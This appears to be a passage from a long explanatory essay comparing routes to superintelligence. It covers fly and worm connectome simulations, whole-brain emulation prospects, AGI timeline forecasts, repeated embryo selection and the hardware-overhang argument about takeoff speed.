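The sign is positive for an excitatory neuron and negative for an inhibitory one. With these values, a single pulse of input raises the voltage by at most about 16% of *g*, so a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer act repeatedly in quick succession.

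The synapse counts come from the map. Software predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images, and the transmitter determines the sign. The other values come from earlier work on flies, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which is the only value Shiu and colleagues tuned. They chose it so that a strong taste of sugar would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

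### What the fly model got right

That feeding neuron, MN9, lifts part of the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats through. MN9's response to sugar is weak evidence for the model, since the researchers tuned the model to produce that response. But when they shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real wiring.

The researchers then activated 106 types of neuron, both in the model and in living flies, where they used light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. That is 95% accuracy, but someone who guessed "no" every time would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding these 106.

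Some of the model's correct predictions were less obvious. It predicted that one class of taste neurons, thought to attract flies to low levels of salt, would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same target, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The direct synapse counts alone could not have shown this, because the difference seems to come from inhibition that reaches the target through other neurons.

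These pathways are short, and most of the model does not fire while they are active. Even the strongest sugar signal activates only 455 of its neurons. The rest stay quiet because the model gives every neuron a resting firing rate of zero, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time, to test which ones mattered, so Schons isn't quite right to say that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with feeding.

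Inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect in the model, which is probably why it wrongly predicted the effect of one type of feeding neuron. It also missed the role of another type, which appears to communicate through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act outside synapses. The model leaves out neuropeptides, along with hunger, learning, the shapes of neurons, and electrical junctions that pass current directly between cells.

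Working out whether a connection excites or inhibits can also require knowledge from outside the map. Glutamate, a common transmitter, excites some fly neurons and inhibits others. Based on earlier experiments, Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and false positives in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. So the model required some measurements beyond the wiring, but only once, not for each fly.

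### A complete map and a virtual body

The brain map used by Shiu and colleagues lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls its legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, September 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a single male fly. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the work, puts the human labour at 44 person-years in its announcement, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. It also reports that under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, and that these small differences in wiring help produce very different behaviour.

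Even a finished map has errors. An earlier version of the paper *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* reports that about 18% of the synaptic contacts the software found were false and that the software missed about 19% of the real ones. These errors largely cancel out in a connection made of fifty synapses, but they matter more in one made of only two or three.

Several groups have now attached fly wiring maps to virtual bodies. The most publicised work is by Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu leads engineering. In March 2026 it released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads the activity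 of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward", and passes these to separate controllers that move the legs. The movement then changes what the fly senses.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The company's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and they used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons. They describe the simulated fly's vision as "decorative", because it barely affects its behaviour, and say that plasticity and learning are largely missing. On their own page, they warn against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. This account is much more modest than the announcement, which said the company had "uploaded" a fly.

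Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter, researchers at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body. They trained a separate neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically. If a trained network can produce realistic walking from the wrong animal's brain, realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is right.

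After the release of the male map, many amateurs posted videos of fly brains playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most of the projects whose source he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one song and couldn't play others, because it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the map, or adjusted the map's own connections until the fly succeeded. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research-grade problem.

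### Running the whole loop without training

A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) came closer to solving it in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a model from a separate map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu's values for the neurons, and placed the model in a virtual body without any training. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls.

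| Version of the fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired at random, with each neuron's number of connections unchanged | 5.80 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The mushroom body is the part of the fly's brain that learns about odours. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached about 2% of the odour sources. So the fly's senses and movements formed a feedback loop, which depended on the real wiring.

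But the brain model contributed less than the scores suggest. A rule written by the researchers steers the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The brain model supplies only a single number for how attractive the odour is. In a separate arena with three odour sources, the researchers replaced that number with a constant. A fly without a mushroom body then found all three sources every time, and a fly with scrambled wiring found 2.55 on average.

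Tests of individual pathways were more revealing, because they didn't depend on that rule. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles were known from experiments, and seven passed. Signals generally got through if a pathway supplied at least about 2% of its target's incoming synapses. One pathway that failed begins with the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. This neuron has only 13 ordinary synapses onto the jump's motor neuron, because in a real fly much of the signal crosses electrical junctions that the map doesn't include. When the researchers added those junctions by hand, the pathway worked.

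Walking gives a similarly mixed result. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the leg circuits from two maps and compared them with randomly rewired versions. Many of the rewired networks produced a rhythm at least as strong as the real ones, so a walking rhythm is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring. One real network did better than its rewired versions at making opposing muscles alternate. On a scale where perfect alternation scores 1, it scored 0.31 and the best rewired version about 0.15. The real wiring clearly matters here, though a score of 0.31 is far short of a walking fly's coordination. *The cyborg fly* (2026) ran both whole-nervous-system maps in virtual bodies and found that reflexes came from the wiring but coordination needed artificial stand-ins.

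A fly's wiring map seems to be enough to predict which neurons take part in many simple behaviours, but it isn't yet enough on its own to produce any complex behaviour.

### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. In 2011, David Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that it was still open. A lack of computing power can't be the reason, since a computer from the 1980s could have simulated 302 simple neurons.

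The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* predicts its neural activity poorly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. The researchers repeated the experiment with mutant worms and showed that part of the difference comes from signals that travel outside synapses. These signals form a dense network, according to *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, and some of its main hubs are neurons that biologists have hardly studied.

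Wiring predicts neural responses better in the fly than in the worm, even though the fly has hundreds of times as many neurons, partly because the tests differed. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a fly neuron would respond at all, while Randi and colleagues measured the strength, sign and timing of each signal in the worm. Most worm neurons also don't fire in all-or-nothing spikes, so the simple model used for flies suits them badly.

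The missing values are hard to measure. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings too fast for tracking software. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, the data also come from different worms, so researchers can't combine measurements of molecules, wiring and activity from a single animal. Models of small parts of the nervous system do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes one that covers a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards.

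Supporters of emulation can fairly reply that few people have tried to emulate the worm and that the tools to measure all of its neurons are only now becoming available. But biologists have had the worm's wiring map for forty years, and that history is still evidence against the idea that mapping a brain is most of the work of emulating it.

### Wiring and activity from the same animal

To learn what a wiring map leaves out, researchers need to record a brain's activity and then map the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call such datasets exceptionally rare. The two best known come from a young zebrafish and a mouse.

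Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record nearly the whole brain at once. ZAPBench, a public test for forecasting models, uses a recording of about 70,000 neurons in one larva. Entrants are given a stretch of past activity and predict the next half-minute or so. A team is also mapping the wiring of the same fish. Once that map is ready, researchers can directly measure how much the wiring improves forecasts by comparing models that use it with models that use only past activity. But the recording captures each neuron only about once a second, and a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so good forecasts wouldn't show that a model has the fast dynamics right.

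The mouse dataset, MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the tissue, which contains some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The dataset is the best resource for learning how structure relates to function in a mammal, but it covers only about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain. Many fibres enter the block from neurons outside it, so anyone modelling the block has to guess much of its input.

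Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that teams had imaged several larval zebrafish brains and were proofreading the maps. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described its research on fish and mice as ongoing. It also called the male fly map the largest brain map to date, so nobody had yet completed a map of a mouse brain.

### Plasticity is the largest gap

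All the models described so far, apart from one experiment by Minnick and colleagues, keep their connections fixed, so they can react but can't form lasting memories. The emulation route to superintelligence depends on emulations that do research, which is largely learning, so their connections must be able to change.

Reproducing a brain's ability to learn requires two kinds of information about its synapses, and a scan can provide at most one of them. The first is each synapse's current strength, which reflects what the brain has already learned and may be partly visible in the synapse's size and shape. The second is the rule by which each synapse will change in response to future experience. A scan is a single snapshot, so it doesn't record change, and because it destroys the tissue, researchers can't scan a brain, teach it something and scan it again. They can follow small numbers of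 synapses in living animals with light microscopes, or compare trained animals with untrained ones, but both methods give general rules and not the history of a particular brain.

The experiment by Minnick and colleagues shows how much a simulated brain's behaviour depends on the rule for changing its synapses. In real flies, learning to avoid an odour weakens certain synapses that carry signals out of the mushroom body. The researchers wrote that rule into their model and supplied the punishment signal themselves. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

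The simulated flies also avoided the odour if they had received the punishment without it, so their avoidance doesn't show that they had learned to connect the two. In the model, about 68% of the neurons that encode odours in the mushroom body keep firing once triggered, whether or not an odour is present. In real flies, only 5 to 10% respond to any given odour. With so many neurons always active, the model couldn't link the punishment to a particular odour. The researchers had to weaken one class of synapses to 15% of the strength implied by the map before the simulated flies learned the connection. They knew which result to aim for because other scientists had measured it in living flies, but no such measurement exists for most circuits in the human brain.

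The fly is also an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains differ little from one animal to the next and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. A method that works for a fly could therefore fail for a mouse, and would be most likely to fail for a human, whose useful skills are nearly all learned.

### An experiment that could settle it

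A convincing test would check whether researchers can tell from a scan what an individual animal has learned. Suppose one team trains 20 flies, half to avoid one odour and half to avoid another, and then preserves their brains. A second team, which isn't told how each fly was trained, maps each brain, runs a model built from the map and predicts which odour that fly would avoid. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A generic fly model would do no better than chance, because it would give the same answer for every fly.

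Each map would take 44 person-years, although the team could save work by mapping only the mushroom body. Today's maps may also not be good enough. The one Minnick and colleagues used shows about 37 outgoing links for each odour-encoding neuron, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. Those links include the synapses that change when a fly learns.

Success would be strong evidence that a scan preserves memories in a form that a model can use. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the memory might be stored in proteins that an electron microscope doesn't show. The team could then repeat the test with expansion microscopy, which can label those proteins, and see whether the predictions improved. Zanichelli and colleagues propose small-animal studies that would include such molecular data alongside wiring and activity.

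A harder version would also test the learning rule. The second team would train its emulations on a new task to predict how quickly each fly would learn it and what the fly would forget. The scan would have killed the original flies, so the team would have to compare the emulations with living flies given the same training, or with learning that the first team had recorded earlier and kept secret. Both versions would be much closer to what a human emulation requires if they used mice, which learn far more than flies and vary more between individuals.

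## Which route's requirements will be met first

Until a test like that succeeds, nobody will know how much researchers must measure to emulate a human brain, so any date for a human emulation is provisional. The other two routes also have unmet requirements. Software can't yet learn continually on the job, and the stronger genetic methods depend on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which no laboratory can do reliably.

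Parents can already buy embryo selection, but raising a few children's IQs by a few points doesn't start a takeoff. It is more useful to compare when the routes could produce AGI, a working human emulation, and a sizeable group of people well above today's range of ability.

### When forecasters expect AGI

In April and May 2026, a regular survey asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) when they expected AGI to arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the survey, which defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that only matched the median person would presumably arrive earlier.

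The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. When the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century is included, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

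People who follow the leading AI companies closely tend to expect faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. An Automated Coder is narrower than AGI, and the forecasters assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

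The simplest version of their method starts from uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies write software with AI's help. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the target would then take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, until May 2028. If present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. Changing only the doubling time, to ten months, has about the same effect, and both changes together move the date to early 2034.

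The three forecasters also differ in how uncertain they are. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after April 2030, while Lifland gives a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. Their medians can move quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the length of the programming tasks that AI could finish was doubling faster than he had thought.

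In November 2026, after the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said 2027 could be the year superintelligence changes humanity's future, according to The News International's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

### How recent forecasts turned out

One way to choose between these groups is to check their past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

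| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
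| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on both tests in the table, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb suddenly.

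This record is a good reason to move the survey's AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Most of the large misses were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The survey's definition of AGI covers every desk occupation, including many where good work is hard to check, so progress towards it could be slower than progress on tests.

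Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Tripling the time to Wang's date would put superintelligence no later than about 2030. But the rule is based on 18 months of much more modest predictions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence.

### Dates for emulation and enhancement

Schons expects researchers to emulate small brains first, then mouse brains, then human brains. He thinks that with about $100 million, they could build an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

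He calls these dates optimistic and gives them very wide margins. Either project could cost ten times as much. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The late-2040s date also depends on researchers inferring most neural activity from the brain's structure and molecules instead of recording it, an approach that Schons describes as speculative and underexplored. Recording a whole human brain 200 times a second would need nearly a million times the capacity of today's best optical methods. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to record neural activity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and at that pace the required increase would take about another 50 years.

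The best evidence for faster progress is the mouse wiring map. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust expected one to take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a path to finishing it in about five years for $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. If methods for measuring activity improved as much, a human emulation could arrive sooner than he predicts. But the five-year map is still only a possibility. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and does not aim to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring map until 2033.

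The slowest step in genetic enhancement is growing up. A person takes about 25 years to get from conception to a first job as a researcher, and the remaining laboratory work has to come before that. If laboratories could make healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells tomorrow, ten rounds of embryo selection would take about five years, and the resulting researchers would start work around 2057. They would start around 2067 if the laboratory work takes another ten years, or around 2087 if it takes thirty. Cautious doctors might also want to watch a small first group grow up before treating many more embryos.

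Editing genes in adults or connecting their brains with implants would avoid this wait, but neither method can yet reach enough brain cells.

| Route | Main things missing | Cost of getting there | Slowest step | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as software | Continual learning, very long tasks, robust planning | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which companies already spend | Unknown; perhaps a new idea | Around 2030 to the 2060s |
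| Generic human emulation | Rules for activity and learning; cheaper scanning | Tens of billions of dollars, perhaps ten times more | Getting smaller brains right first | Late 2040s to 2090s |
| Repeated embryo selection | Eggs and sperm made from stem cells | $1 million to $100 million, by Gwern's estimate | Children growing up | Late 2050s to 2080s |

Cost is a poor guide to which route's requirements will be met first. Repeated embryo selection is by far the cheapest of the three to develop, but spending more can't make the children grow up faster. Software costs the most, but companies can fund each version by selling the previous one. Emulation is harder to fund this way because an unfinished emulation has few buyers.

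Software is the clear favourite to come first, even though Schons's date for emulation, the late 2040s, is slightly earlier than the experts' median of 2050 for software. His date is optimistic, so it isn't directly comparable with a median. The experts' date may also be too late, since forecasters have been underestimating AI. And the first emulation would fall far short of the survey's standard for AGI, because an hour of its work would cost $40,000 if it needs 20,000 GPUs that each rent for about $2 an hour.

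### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Bostrom argues that anyone who tries to build a brain emulation may end up with neuromorphic AI instead, according to *Superintelligence 27*, another guide to his book. This could happen even if the work is well funded, because an emulation requires every important detail of an entire brain, while neuromorphic AI requires only a few useful principles. Emulation researchers would probably learn such principles from flies and mice long before they could scan a human brain. If they worked out how a fly's synapses store a new memory without erasing old ones, AI companies could try the same rule in a neural network within months.

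*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three machine routes by the technologies they need. AI built from the ground up, which Eth calls de novo, needs only AI research and better hardware, and progress in either speeds up the other. Neuromorphic AI needs hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain. Emulating a particular person needs more hardware and much more detailed knowledge of neurons than neuromorphic AI does.

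Eth also thought emulation was unlikely without nanoscale neural probes small enough to measure the chemistry inside synapses in a living brain. Eth argued that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells, and that no existing method could follow it across a large circuit in a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on neurons in a dish, but Eth objected that neurons may behave differently outside the brain.

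Expansion microscopy has since weakened part of this case, because it can show which proteins are at a synapse without any probe. But it works only on dead tissue. The poor match between the worm's wiring and its neural activity supports Eth's view that researchers also need measurements from living brains.

Eth expected neuromorphic AI and emulation to mature at about the same time because they share many requirements. Probes would speed up both but help emulation more, so whether probes arrived even a few years earlier or later could decide which came first. A generic human emulation, the kind Schons expects, would fall between the two in Eth's scheme. The more its builders fill gaps in their data with general rules, the more it resembles neuromorphic AI.

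Today's AI was developed mostly by the de novo route. Artificial neural networks began as a loose imitation of neurons, but the researchers who built current language models didn't work from brain scans. This supports Eth's comparison, since the route with the shortest list of requirements has advanced fastest. Eth also expected AI research to help neuroscience, and PATHFINDER is a clear example.

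The same history is weaker evidence about Bostrom's argument, because emulation has attracted so little money and so few people that his prediction has hardly been tested. So far, AI has given brain mapping more practical help than it has received in return. His argument may still be correct, but AI's progress has made it less important, because work on emulation can't trigger an AI race that is already well under way. It would matter again if software stalled on something that brains do well, such as continual learning.

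### Whether AI could deliver the other routes afterwards

If AGI comes first, it might quickly supply what the other routes lack. Schons is sceptical about this for emulation. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but the work has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. If AI made half of a 20-year project a hundred times faster but couldn't speed up the other half, the project would still take just over ten years. Schons adds that much of the skill comes from years of hands-on training, that the equipment is expensive, and that work on human brain tissue faces ethical limits. Scientists might also discover that a model needs hundreds of kinds of molecular label, not just a few.

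Human emulation would be easier if an AGI arrived tomorrow and could design every experiment and trace every neuron at almost no cost. It would still take at least six months, and more probably over a year, according to one estimate from 2026, even with about $10 billion to spend on equipment, because the remaining work is physical and most of it has to happen in sequence.

Researchers would begin by measuring how neurons change as they learn. Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. Researchers would then stimulate each neuron and destroy it to read its molecular state, so they could read it at only one moment. To see a synapse a week after an event, they would have to wait a week. They could simulate the molecules instead, but with current methods a simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as a real one.

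The next step would be a complete trial on a mouse, because scanning destroys the brain, and a team that missed an important molecule in a human donor couldn't go back and look for it. The trial would also have to show that the emulation learns properly, since it might behave normally for an hour and then drift over several months as small errors in its learning rules added up. Checking for this takes time, particularly if the emulation runs no faster than a living brain.

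The team would scan a person only after that. It would use expansion microscopy, cutting the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would need four or five days to set in gel, swell, absorb the stains and go through the microscope. If each also needed an hour and a half of handling, the handling would total 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people or an equivalent number of robots. Finishing the imaging in a year would take about 16,500 of the fast microscopes that nobody has yet built, and finishing in three months would take 66,000. Factories now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

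Six months therefore looks more like a lower limit than a forecast, because it assumes every stage works the first time. A superintelligent system might find a better scanning method, but it would still have to collect petabytes of information spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of brain tissue.

AGI could therefore arrive before emulation and still bring it forward by many years. If AGI came in 2032 and a human emulation took three more years, the emulation would arrive more than a decade before Schons's date. That would be early enough to contribute to a software takeoff that lasted decades, but a takeoff that lasted months would be mostly over by then.

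AI could help less with genetic enhancement. If AGI arrived in 2030 and solved the remaining problems with eggs and sperm within a year, the first enhanced researchers would still not arrive until about 2061, after five years of selection and 25 years of growing up. The software takeoff would already have ended unless it lasted three decades. Methods for adults could be quicker, but doctors would still have to follow patients long enough to find delayed side effects.

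### What could reverse the order

A long halt to AI development would give the other routes time to catch up, and the idea has some support among researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems.

The halt would have to last more than 20 years to reach even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If a ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 13% chance of lasting 40. At 10% a year, those chances fall to 12% and 1.5%. A ban that restricted large computing clusters or the AI tools that trace neurons would also slow emulation. Genetic enhancement needs less of either, so a strict and lasting ban would favour it most.

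Software could also stall without a ban, for instance if current methods never achieve continual learning. The survey experts' median figures imply about a 40% chance that AGI arrives after 2065 or not at all this century. A human emulation could be running by 2065 even if it came 15 years later than Schons hopes. Todd's scoring suggests that 40% is too high, but recent progress doesn't rule out a stall on an ability that existing tests hardly measure.

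The other possibility is a very large increase in funding for neuroscience. Schons's estimate for the whole human project is less than AI companies now spend in a year. Money would help with scanning almost immediately. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain has 20 electron microscopes running for five years, and 100 microscopes could collect the same images in one. More money would do less to speed up the discovery of learning rules, because each experiment has to wait for the results of earlier ones.

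Donors might also choose a different kind of brain model. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a privately funded project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The scans will measure blood flow and magnetic fields, not the connections between individual neurons, so the result would be a simulation, not an emulation. If a much larger programme discovered how the cortex learns, AI companies could use the discovery immediately, and the extra funding might speed up software more than emulation.

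## Whether spare computing power would make the change abrupt

A long delay in reaching human-level AI or a working brain emulation could make the takeoff faster once it begins. Computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for whatever is still missing. When they succeed, a budget that would once have paid for running a single artificial mind may pay for thousands. This problem, called hardware overhang, doesn't apply to biological enhancement, because nobody can copy an enhanced person onto spare hardware.

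### Why an early transition should be slower

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast by several prominent AI researchers. They expected that processing power greater than a brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would probably write human-level AI within two decades after that, so it would exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the claim about programmers, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to write the program. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg grants that these critics have some evidence, since hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

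Shulman and Sandberg then ask what would follow the first success if each side were right. If hardware is the limit, researchers know roughly what to build and are waiting for a big enough computer. The first team will succeed as soon as it can afford a machine that is just big enough. It will have little computing power left for a second copy, so the takeoff can at first go only as fast as hardware improves.

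If ideas are the limit, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers search for the missing insight. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or run a few copies much faster. People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly smooth transition, and pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

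The size of the overhang depends on the length of the wait. Suppose a fixed budget can run one copy today, and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold each year, as it has for decades. If a project starts today and keeps adding hardware as prices fall, its copies will do about 140 years of work in the first ten years. The last column shows how quickly a later project could do the same amount of work.

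| Years until the missing idea arrives | Copies on the first day | Time to do 140 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 years |
| 5 | 8 | 5.3 years |
| 10 | 58 | 20 months |
| 20 | 3,300 | 15 days |
| 30 | 190,000 | 6 hours |

A late but smooth transition is easier to defend if hardware progress stalls as well. If computing power per dollar grew by only 10% a year, a twenty-year wait would allow about seven copies instead of 3,300.

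The last column also assumes that the work divides neatly among the copies, which conflicts with Sandberg's explanation of why software progress is slow. He suggests that progress in AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in order. Ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand people would do in ten. If so, 3,300 artificial researchers won't work 3,300 times as fast as one, and the bottleneck that delayed the first AI will also slow its successors.

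Salamon (2011) partly answers this by pointing out that software can think faster as well as multiply. A mind that runs a hundred times as fast as a person gets through a long chain of reasoning a hundred times as quickly, even though each step depends on the one before. The extra speed doesn't help with experiments that take a fixed time. Recent chips have also improved more by doing many calculations at once than by doing each one faster, so developers may have to use much of the overhang for extra copies instead of extra speed.

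### The argument between Hanson and Shulman

Shulman had made a version of this argument about emulations in 2008, in an exchange with Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He expected most to fail, and one to eventually produce an emulation that was sane and cooperative but far too expensive to be useful, with its rivals no more than about a year behind.

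The leading team would then look for shortcuts in the simulation. Hanson thought it would easily reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude, but that further reductions would get harder. The team would start selling emulated workers when they cost less than the people they replaced, but regulators and customers might need months or years to adapt. Competitors would copy the main ideas, and the gains would spread through the economy.

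A thousandfold saving would cut the cost of an hour of emulation from about $40,000 to $40, less than many engineers earn in an hour. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could then run 5,000 copies instead of five.

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman replied that this is the point at which growth could explode. Once an emulated engineer is cheaper than a human one, the team no longer needs to recruit and train people. It can copy its best engineer as many times as its hardware allows. Shulman described the result with a simple model:

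d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the number of researcher-years spent improving the emulation, and *h* is the amount of hardware. The efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises with *s*. Shulman argued that steady growth would require an unlikely balance between these quantities. With much less hardware, self-improvement would become very slow, and with ten times as much it would become explosively fast.

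The equation supports the weaker conclusion that spare hardware can shorten a takeoff from years to days but can't turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. With ten times as much hardware, everything happens ten times as fast, but the growth curve keeps its shape. If efficiency is proportional to past research, and a small hardware base doubles the stock of research every year, ten times as much hardware would double it every five weeks, and a thousand times as much every nine hours. If efficiency rises only with the square root of past research, percentage growth slows however much hardware the team has, although a large base gets through the early gains very quickly.

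Shulman also explained where the hardware might come from. A government could assign the project a large share of its country's server farms, enough for millions of copies. A private company could sell music, games and books that its emulations had made at high speed, or secretly ask a few billionaires for server time. The 2010 argument therefore has a gap. The first team may use all the computing power it can afford, but the rest of the world has far more, and a successful demonstration would give others a reason to provide it.

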